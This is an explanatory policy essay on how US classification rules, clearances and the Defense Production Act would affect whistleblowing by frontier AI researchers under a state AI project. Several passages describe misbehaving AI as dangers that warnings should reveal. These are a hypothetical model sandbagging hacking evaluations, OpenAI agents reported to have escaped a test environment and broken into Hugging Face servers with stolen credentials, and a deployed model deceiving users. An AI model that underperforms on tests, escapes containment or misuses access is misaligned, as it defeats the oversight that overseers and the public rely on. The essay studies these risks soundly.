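# Whistleblowing under national-security secrecy if frontier AI becomes a state project

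## Whistleblowing, state secrecy and the argument to be tested

In whistleblowing, an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The insider may be a contractor or a current or former employee, and may report through an official channel or directly to the public. US law protects insiders from reprisal for some of these reports, which are called protected disclosures. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, its form and who receives it, so the same facts can be protected in a letter to a regulator but not in an email to a newspaper.

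Insiders are an important source of warnings about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the work of building them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might detect AI threats, places developers' employees among the first to know what a dangerous model can do. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expects the technical teams working directly with the models in a government-run programme to see a risk first. Today those teams work mostly for private companies. If the US government came to own or direct frontier AI development, or to control it closely enough to impose its secrecy rules on the staff (a "state project"), employees who now risk losing their jobs for giving a warning could be committing a crime.

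### What counts as whistleblowing

Several other acts resemble whistleblowing and sometimes become it. Internal dissent, one of them, is disagreement with a decision, voiced to colleagues and superiors. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes spending months asking senior people to help hold the company to its commitment against supporting "killer robots", which nearly all of them declined to do. Dissent becomes whistleblowing when the insider stops arguing about policy and reports a specific wrong or danger to someone with the power to deal with it, though people often do both in the same meeting.

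A person can resign in protest, which means leaving and saying why, without revealing confidential information. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model), left Anthropic in September 2026 and posted a resignation letter on X. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation.

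Leaking is passing confidential material to an outsider without authorisation, usually to a journalist and usually anonymously. Some leakers are whistleblowers, while others want revenge or want to test reactions to a policy. Espionage is gathering or passing secrets to benefit a foreign power, and spies do not want anyone to be warned. US prosecutors can charge both leakers and spies under the Espionage Act of 1917, because it covers the disclosure of national defence information in general. The government has used it to charge people who gave documents to newspapers, including Daniel Ellsberg and Edward Snowden.

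Scholars also disagree about how broadly to define whistleblowing. Peter Jubb's "restrictive definition", which *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites, includes only disclosures that leave the organisation and enter the public record. It therefore excludes a secret complaint to a government inspector. A broader definition is more useful for a state project, because almost every lawful report from inside it would stay secret.

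### How the United States keeps and oversees secrets

Classified information is information the government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. Officials mark it Confidential if they expect disclosure to cause damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage.

A person needs a security clearance to see classified information. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that the person can be trusted with information up to a given classification level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may see only the classified information that their job requires, so two engineers with the same clearance might be forbidden to discuss their work with each other. For its most sensitive activities, the government sets up special access programmes, which limit who may know about them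 more tightly than the classification level alone would.

A company owns its trade secrets and can choose to disclose them. It mostly enforces silence through dismissal and lawsuits, which can leave an employee who speaks out unemployed and in debt. Classified information belongs to the government, which can also prosecute people who disclose it.

Two kinds of overseer, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, can receive reports of problems in classified work. An inspector general is an official within a government body who investigates waste, abuse and illegality there and reports to its head and to Congress. The intelligence committees, one in the House and one in the Senate, oversee the intelligence agencies and may receive classified complaints. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) sets out how intelligence staff and contractors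 can bring such a complaint to Congress.

### How AI company staff raise the alarm now

Nothing like that apparatus governs the private AI companies. Their staff have a patchwork of company policies, some statutes and the open internet.

AI companies' own whistleblowing policies are fairly new. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to do so. Earlier in 2024, OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign sweeping non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. It apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, had refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a support group. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open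 letter asking for a "right to warn".

The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal conduct, while much of what worried them broke no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) made a similar point in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, noting that California's whistleblower statute, then the most important protection available to frontier AI staff, covered only reports of law-breaking. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which protects some frontier AI employees who report catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if no one had broken a law. It would cover only reports made inside the company or to appropriate government officials. Bullock and Arnold point out that it would not protect disclosures to the press,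 and probably would not protect concerns about highly speculative harms.

People mostly raise concerns internally first. In six cases where the whistleblower's identity is known, the AI Whistleblower Initiative found that the insider tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed every time. The finding about the order is easier to believe than the success rate, which is probably too high because six cases is a small sample and cases with a named whistleblower are likely to be the ones that drew attention.

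A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how harsh such conflicts can be even when no classified information is involved. In July the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, METR's technical point of contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

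OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

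The three give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had checked in with his reporting line throughout. Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email account, which she had received for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three denied being the source of a press leak about a new model design, and they warned that the way they were fired was frightening their remaining colleagues.

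Nobody outside OpenAI can yet settle who is right, because the company has not published its evidence and the researchers have a stake in the dispute. It is also unclear whether "whistleblower" is the right word, since the three describe their outside contacts as ordinary work, not as a report of wrongdoing. Still, within about a week of the first report they were able to publish a four-page letter online and argue their side under their own names. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions and asked it to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. The lawmakers also wrote that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and that the executives had answered that the tests needed to move fast so the models could ship on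 time.

### The researcher with the bad test result

A similar disagreement could arise in a state project. A researcher on the evaluation team gives a new model a set of hacking tasks, and it does badly. The researcher rewrites the same tasks to look like routine engineering work, and the scores jump. One explanation is that the model recognises when it is being tested and underperforms on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Another is that models are sensitive to wording and the gap means little. The researcher thinks the first explanation is more likely but isn't sure. The managers see the same scores, prefer the second explanation, and decide to continue training because they believe a rival state is close behind.

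If the researcher is right, the potential harm is serious. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that sandbagging could lead a project to deploy a model internally, or give it wider permissions, because it appears safe when it is both able and inclined to do catastrophic harm. But the case would be awkward to report. The managers have concealed nothing from their superiors and have broken no obvious law. The evidence is only suggestive, the harm has not yet happened, and the dispute could be described as a technical disagreement that the researcher lost.

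Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose safety test reveals that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds flimsy safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether even this would be illegal. In a state project, by contrast, there may be no public statement that could be false.

At a company, this researcher could complain internally, approach a government official or a member of Congress, or resign and post a letter. Doing so would probably end the researcher's career and might lead to a lawsuit. In the state project, the test scores, the reworded tasks and quite possibly the model's existence are classified, and the researcher holds a clearance that the government can revoke. Which laws apply also depends on whether the researcher works for a federal agency or a contractor.

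### The argument

The worry that secrecy would narrow such warnings can be put as five premises.

1. A state project would classify most of the evidence that its AI is dangerous.
2. The lawful channels for classified evidence are narrow and fit AI danger poorly.
3. People who use those channels can lose their clearance and career, with little recourse.
4. Going public with the evidence is a crime, whatever the motive.
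5. The few people who may lawfully listen are less able or less willing to stop the work than the audience of an open warning would be.

Therefore, fewer warnings would reach anyone who could halt development, and those that did would arrive later.

The reasons people give for wanting a state project support the first premise. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) includes the claim that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that agents of the Chinese Communist Party have infiltrated them, and it links calls for deeper government involvement to that danger. A government that took over frontier AI to keep it from spies would have strong reason to classify heavily, because information such as a list of what a model can do is useful to a foreign intelligence service for much the same reasons that it is useful to a safety researcher.

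Current law leaves real doubt about the second and third. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the extent of existing protection for whistleblowers in a government-led project "unclear". A federal statute protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but the sandbagging result is hard to fit under that standard. Experts disagree about how likely such dangers are and when they would arrive, and a researcher who is two-thirds convinced may struggle to show that a danger is specific.

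The argument depends mostly on its second and fifth premises. The fourth, the threat of prosecution for calling a newspaper, matters mainly to a researcher who has no working lawful channel to a competent listener. A defender of a state project has the best grounds to dispute the fifth, because a president could order a training run to stop and a newspaper reader could not. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single government project could set one threshold for pausing without fearing that a less careful company would overtake it.

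The conclusion is also a comparison, so it depends on how well open warnings work today, and their record is mixed. Congress responded quickly to Coxon's letter. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that by 10 September lawmakers were calling for new rules, and The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) listed Coxon as a witness at a city council hearing within the month. Calls for rules and a hearing are much weaker results than a halted training run. The OpenAI affair is stronger evidence that an open audience has influence. By the lawmakers' account, the company has paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and twenty members of Congress are publicly pressing it to keep the pause until independent oversight exists. They can do so because they know about the pause.

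## What a state AI project could be, and how far the United States has gone

The argument's first premise is that a state project would classify most of the evidence of danger. How well this holds depends on the kind of state involvement. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's own test result stays outside the classification system, but the same result may be classified if it comes from work under a government contract. The researcher's employer also helps determine which legal protections apply.

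State control of frontier AI can take at least five forms, and one company could be subject to several of them at once.

| Form of control | Who employs the researcher | Whose secrecy rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies test a company's models with its consent | The company | The company's, except for classified benchmarks and any classified results that agencies share with cleared staff |
| A company supplies models on classified networks | The company, as a government contractor | The company's for the model, the government's for what agencies do with it |
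| The government compels a company to accept a contract | The company | The company's, plus any secrecy the contract imposes |
| A single centralised project | A federal agency, or a contractor that runs the laboratory | The government's, for almost everything |
| Nationalisation | The government, or a corporation it owns | Whatever the government decides |

Voluntary testing changes the least for a whistleblower. Suppose the researcher who reworded the hacking tasks works for a company that has given an agency early access to its model. Because the scores come from company work, talking about them would breach an employment contract. A government evaluator who found the same thing during a classified assessment could face prosecution for telling a newspaper.

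Agencies keep their classified networks off the internet to protect the secrets on them. A company that supplies a model for such a network needs some employees with security clearances to install and maintain it. If the model fails in a way that appears only in intelligence work, those employees may know about the failure but be forbidden to describe it to the uncleared colleagues who trained the model.

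A compelled contract binds the company, but its engineers still work for it and can resign. Any new secrecy would come from the contract's terms. If the work is classified, the staff who do it are in the same position as cleared employees at any defence firm.

A centralised project would gather leading researchers, chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into one programme under government direction. Its scientists might work for contractors rather than the civil service. At Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs, most civilian scientists worked for the University of California under a government contract. An AI project organised this way would put researchers under full government secrecy but give many of them only the legal protections of contractor employees.

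Nationalisation transfers ownership of a company to the state, but it does not determine whether the company's work is secret. The federal government controls Amtrak, the passenger railway, whose timetables are public, while private firms build secret aircraft. A nationalised AI company could in principle publish its safety tests.

### The Defense Production Act

The government's best-known tool for compelling companies to cooperate is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes several powers in Title I, the part of the Act that allows compulsion. A priority order requires a company to fill the government's order before others for something it already sells. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. The president can also require a company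 to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defence. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are largely untested.

Those limits mattered on 24 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract that prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January Hegseth had ordered that, within 180 days, all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept and threatened to invoke the Act if it refused.

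Whether the threat had a legal basis depends on exactly what the government would have demanded. It might have wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions. In the government's view, that is an existing product on different terms, which the allocation power's language about conditions seems to cover. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service, and that Claude without them is a different product, which it does not sell. The distinction matters because the Act does not clearly authorise the government to make a company supply something new. Some agencies think it does, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have needed to be explicit. By default, the Act's regulations also let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language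 arguably favours the government here, though neither side is certain to win.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous statutes. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training a model is a form of expression, a question no court has settled.

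This dispute matters for warnings because a company was a party to it. Because the Act carries criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest and ask a court for a restraining order within days. A private developer that objects to a government demand has lawyers, money and a press office, so the public may learn of the demand without a leak from employees. A centralised project would have no independent company to object, so warning the public would depend more on individual insiders.

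The Act also includes a gentler power, the information-gathering authority in Title VII, which could help warnings reach officials. President Biden used it in an executive order that required AI companies to report on training and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Officials could then learn of dangerous test results without any employee having to blow the whistle. The requirement ended when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

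The Act does not allow nationalisation. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would probably need a new law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime.

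Congress may also narrow the powers that remain. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that, under current law, a president using Title I must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the need cannot be met without significant disruption to the civilian market. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A trade-group notice, ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, lists the Act among the laws that the stopgap bill extends. If that extension ends on 11 December, when the bill's funding does, Congress has only days left to renew the Act.

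Hegseth did not use the Act. By that Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to formally designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and banning its products across the government. Lawfare's analysis found that the designation exceeded what the statute allows. The episode showed that the government has several ways to pressure an AI company and can choose one with a weak legal basis.

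### The United States in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, the United States has no centralised frontier AI project and has not nationalised any AI company. It tests models by agreement with their developers, buys them for military networks and occasionally coerces a developer. It has also begun to classify parts of the process.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the main testing arrangement. Its official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), orders agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to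 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order creates no licence or compulsory review, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, and they finished on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework was unclassified, but the White House would not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

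This is modest evidence for the first premise. The government has only a voluntary scheme, not a state project, but it has already classified the benchmark for assessing models. Secrecy keeps the benchmark from foreign spies and stops developers from training their models specifically to pass it, but also prevents outsiders from checking it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money.

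A sandbagging model could cause such an error by scoring below the threshold and escaping designation. A company researcher who had seen the scores jump after a change of wording would want to know how the NSA had worded its tasks, but could not find out without clearance and a need to know. The scheme is also narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that federal policy has shifted away from AI safety, such as whether a model's values match human ones, and towards security against threats like cyberattacks. It adds that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

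Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum to the military and intelligence agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It pushes agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial models quickly. It lets them develop AI internally where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, but it does not order a frontier project. It also tells agencies to offer willing companies security help, including threat intelligence and personnel vetting, and to plan high-security computing facilities. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

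One clause requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which military missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The motive is sensible, since a commander does not want a supplier to switch off a system during an operation. But suppose a company researcher discovers that a deployed model is deceiving its users and persuades the company's executives to withdraw it. Someone would also have to convince the government before the military's copy could be withdrawn, and neither the order nor the public text of the memorandum sets up a channel for employees who want to report a danger.

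The agreements for classified networks are harder to trace because the companies and the Pentagon disclose little about them. In February, Rozenshtein wrote that leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. An Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News that month, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, described Anthropic as the last of its peers not supplying a new internal military network. So some staff at private AI companies probably already work under both company and government secrecy.

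The government has also shown that it can restrict a model overnight. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic disabled access to both models in response. By November it had publicly released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

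A rule like this changes who can notice a problem at a frontier AI company, because many of the researchers come from abroad. Its effect is similar to that of a clearance requirement, although nobody classified the models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order. The public learned of it because Anthropic announced it, and a government laboratory would have had much less reason to do so.

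Trump has also discussed part-ownership of AI companies. Masnick (2026), in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, describes the president's plan to meet AI executives about government stakes in their companies, after the government had taken stakes in US Steel and the chipmaker Intel. According to later reports, OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake. A stake of that size would give the government a financial interest in the company's success, but it would not change who employs the staff or make any information classified.

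On 29 September, the White House turned to voluntary promises when Trump and executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord asks companies that train frontier models to monitor their capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to bring in an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. If companies carry this out, a worried researcher might be able to take concerns to the auditor or the board committee. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

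Less than a week later, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

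The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

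The task force also includes a consumer-protection regulator, and Trump said it would consult public interest groups and religious organisations, so the choice of Clayton does not prove that the government is about to absorb the companies. The reporting system does give intelligence and defence officials regular reports of incidents at the companies, which no executive order had done since the Biden reporting rule ended. Its weakness is that the company decides what counts as an incident. In the sandbagging case, the managers think nothing has gone wrong, so they would have nothing to report.

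### Whether there should be a state project

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to beat China to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of mental work. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. That would rely on the least disputed power in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government have priority orders filled before others.

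Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case that June in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from determined foreign spies, and that a democratic chain of command should hold so much power, not a chief executive. He predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps with the companies working like defence contractors. Under that arrangement, the researchers might stay with the same employers while their work became secret.

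Security is the strongest argument for a state project, since a company cannot easily run counter-intelligence against a hostile state. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and a centralised project would collect far more of these details than the current testing scheme does. Supporters also argue that a state project would answer to a democratic chain of command. However, voters can hold officials accountable only for what they can learn about, and the secrecy that protects the project from spies would also keep information about it from voters.

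A different argument for public ownership comes from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted to hold. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), published three days later, rejects a taxpayer rescue of the owners and proposes in its subtitle to give them "$20 and bus fare". The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so confiscation on those terms would face an obvious constitutional challenge.

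Opponents also come from several directions. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. This history is a useful warning against panic, but it cannot settle whether the government should control frontier AI. The United States put nuclear weapons under exclusive government control, and few people now think it should have left them to the market. The underlying disagreement is whether frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons or the internet. It resembles both, because the same model can find flaws in a power grid's software and help a pupil with homework.

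Others object less to state power in general than to how particular officials might use it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported a statement that the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim issued after Hegseth's threat. Warren said that Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act to help officials "extort American companies". This objection matters especially for staff who want to raise warnings, because the officials who punished Anthropic for trying to keep limits on the use of its models might also have authority over the staff of a state project.

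The reasons for a takeover would shape its secrecy. The commission and Aschenbrenner are worried about a foreign rival, so their projects would be secret from the first day. Ackerman wants to take AI away from private owners, and also objects that the industry is embedding itself in what the column calls the "Security State". Running a nationalised company as a secret weapons programme would therefore defeat much of the purpose. A company nationalised for these reasons could publish its test results and let its researchers talk. But foreign spies would still be a threat, and officials would have the same reasons to classify information as in any other state project.

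## What classification and secrecy agreements would stop an AI researcher saying

Not every fact about a secret project is automatically secret. Officials have to classify information under rules that the president sets, and limits in those rules could, on paper, leave some evidence of danger unclassified. So the argument's first premise, that most evidence of danger would be classified, depends on how much those limits restrict classification in practice.

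### How information becomes classified

The classification rules are in President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It still appears to be in force, since the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) cited it as authority in the text current in July 2026. A president can replace it without asking Congress.

An official can classify information for the first time only if four conditions are met. The official must have original classification authority, which belongs to the president, the vice president, designated agency heads and officials, and people to whom they delegate it in writing. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must also concern one of eight subjects. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected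 to cause.

AI is not one of the eight subjects, but others on the list can cover it. These include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, cryptology, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. A frontier model that can break into computer networks falls under at least two of these.

Most people who stamp documents leave this judgement to others. They copy the markings from an earlier document or follow a classification guide, in which an official has decided in advance which kinds of information are secret and at what level. This is called derivative classification, and it needs no special authority. In the mid-2010s, agencies reported tens of thousands of original decisions a year and tens of millions of derivative ones. In a state project, the guide would therefore matter more than any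 single decision. An official could write "results of offensive cyber evaluations: Top Secret" in the guide before the researcher in the running example had tested anything, and the scores would be Top Secret as soon as they appeared.

The order also covers discoveries that no classification guide anticipated. Employees and contractors who produce something they believe needs classifying must send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Until it does, they must protect the material as if it were already classified, so a researcher could not discuss such a result even if the agency later decided not to classify it.

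If officials cannot settle on an earlier date, they normally mark information for declassification after 10 years, or up to 25 if it is especially sensitive. They are supposed to leave information unclassified when there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, but the same clause creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

### The ban on hiding mistakes

Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

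The ban on hiding mistakes is easy to satisfy because it concerns motive. Managers who dismissed the sandbagging result might be embarrassed if it came out, but they could also truthfully say that it reveals how well the model can hack. In freedom-of-information cases, courts have accepted that embarrassing information can stay secret if there is an independent security reason. Such a reason would exist for much of the evidence that an AI system is dangerous, because the danger usually lies in what the system can do.

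Limits on classification are weakly enforced, even when there is no valid reason for secrecy. An insider who lawfully holds the information can challenge its classification, and agencies must provide an impartial review, protect the challenger from retribution and allow an appeal to an interagency panel. This safeguard lets a researcher object without revealing anything to outsiders. But reviewers assess whether the information meets the standard for secrecy, and they have no duty to weigh how badly the public needs it. The researcher must also keep the information secret while they decide.

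In theory, officials who classify improperly can face sanctions. J. William Leonard once headed the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government. In 2011, after leaving the office, he filed a complaint seeking sanctions over a document that prosecutors had used in a leak case and that he thought contained nothing worth classifying. The complaint led to no sanctions. An employee who classifies too little can lose a clearance or be prosecuted, so it is safer to classify too much.

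Outsiders can contest secrecy under the Freedom of Information Act. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that agencies may use the classification exemption to withhold only documents that are "in fact properly classified". But judges usually defer to the agency's account of the likely damage from disclosure. A requester also has to know enough about a document to ask for it, so nobody would request the results of a test they had never heard of.

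Congress recognised the problem of over-classification in the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which the Congressional Research Service covers in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Inspectors general reviewed their agencies' classification practices under the Act, but it did not give anyone outside the executive branch the power to release a document.

### Secret from the moment it exists

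Under the Atomic Energy Act, data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment someone creates it until the government decides otherwise, whereas ordinary information is open until an official classifies it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), notes that this "born secret" rule applies regardless of who developed the information or how. According to a history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the original 1946 Act and its 1954 successor were the only US statutes that had set up a programme for restricting information when the history was written.

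The government has applied the rule to private work. The newsletter Secrecy News reported that officials had classified SILEX, a privately developed process for enriching uranium. The newsletter first called the case unique, but printed a correction after the Energy Department's director of classification recalled at least one other.

The best-known test came in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, had used public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. When *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, prepared to publish his article, the government sued. Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only limit free speech for a time. The government dropped the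 case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

The case shows that the government can silence someone who has never worked for it or signed anything, at least for six months. No appeals court decided whether the order was constitutional, which weakens the case as a precedent.

Congress would have to pass a new statute to make AI as a whole "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy, so it does not cover a model's ability to hack or to deceive its testers. Executive Order 13526 covers only information that is owned by, produced by or for, or controlled by the US government. A president who tried to extend it to purely private research would face the objection Truman faced when he seized the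 steel mills, that he lacked authority from Congress. A new statute would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

Under current law, classification could restrict one kind of warning even without a state project. If a company tests whether its model can help someone design a nuclear warhead, and the model produces a good answer, that answer could be Restricted Data even though it came from a private computer. An employee who wanted to warn the public about this danger might be unable to show the evidence.

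The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret when a defence agency believes that publishing the patent application would harm national security, even if the government had no part in the invention. In 1978 the government imposed such an order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, and lifted it within two months after protests. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years. The Act would do little to silence AI staff, because companies usually keep their training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them, and worrying test results are not inventions.

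The government can also restrict private research without a clear legal rule, as the case of cryptography shows. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined cryptography alongside patents and nuclear data, when academics were starting to publish in a field the NSA had once had almost to itself. Something similar is now happening with AI. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the government their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, and the matter stayed secret for months.

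*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that, according to two anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters, three companies paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. It adds that the agency is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and a first look at any significant findings. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

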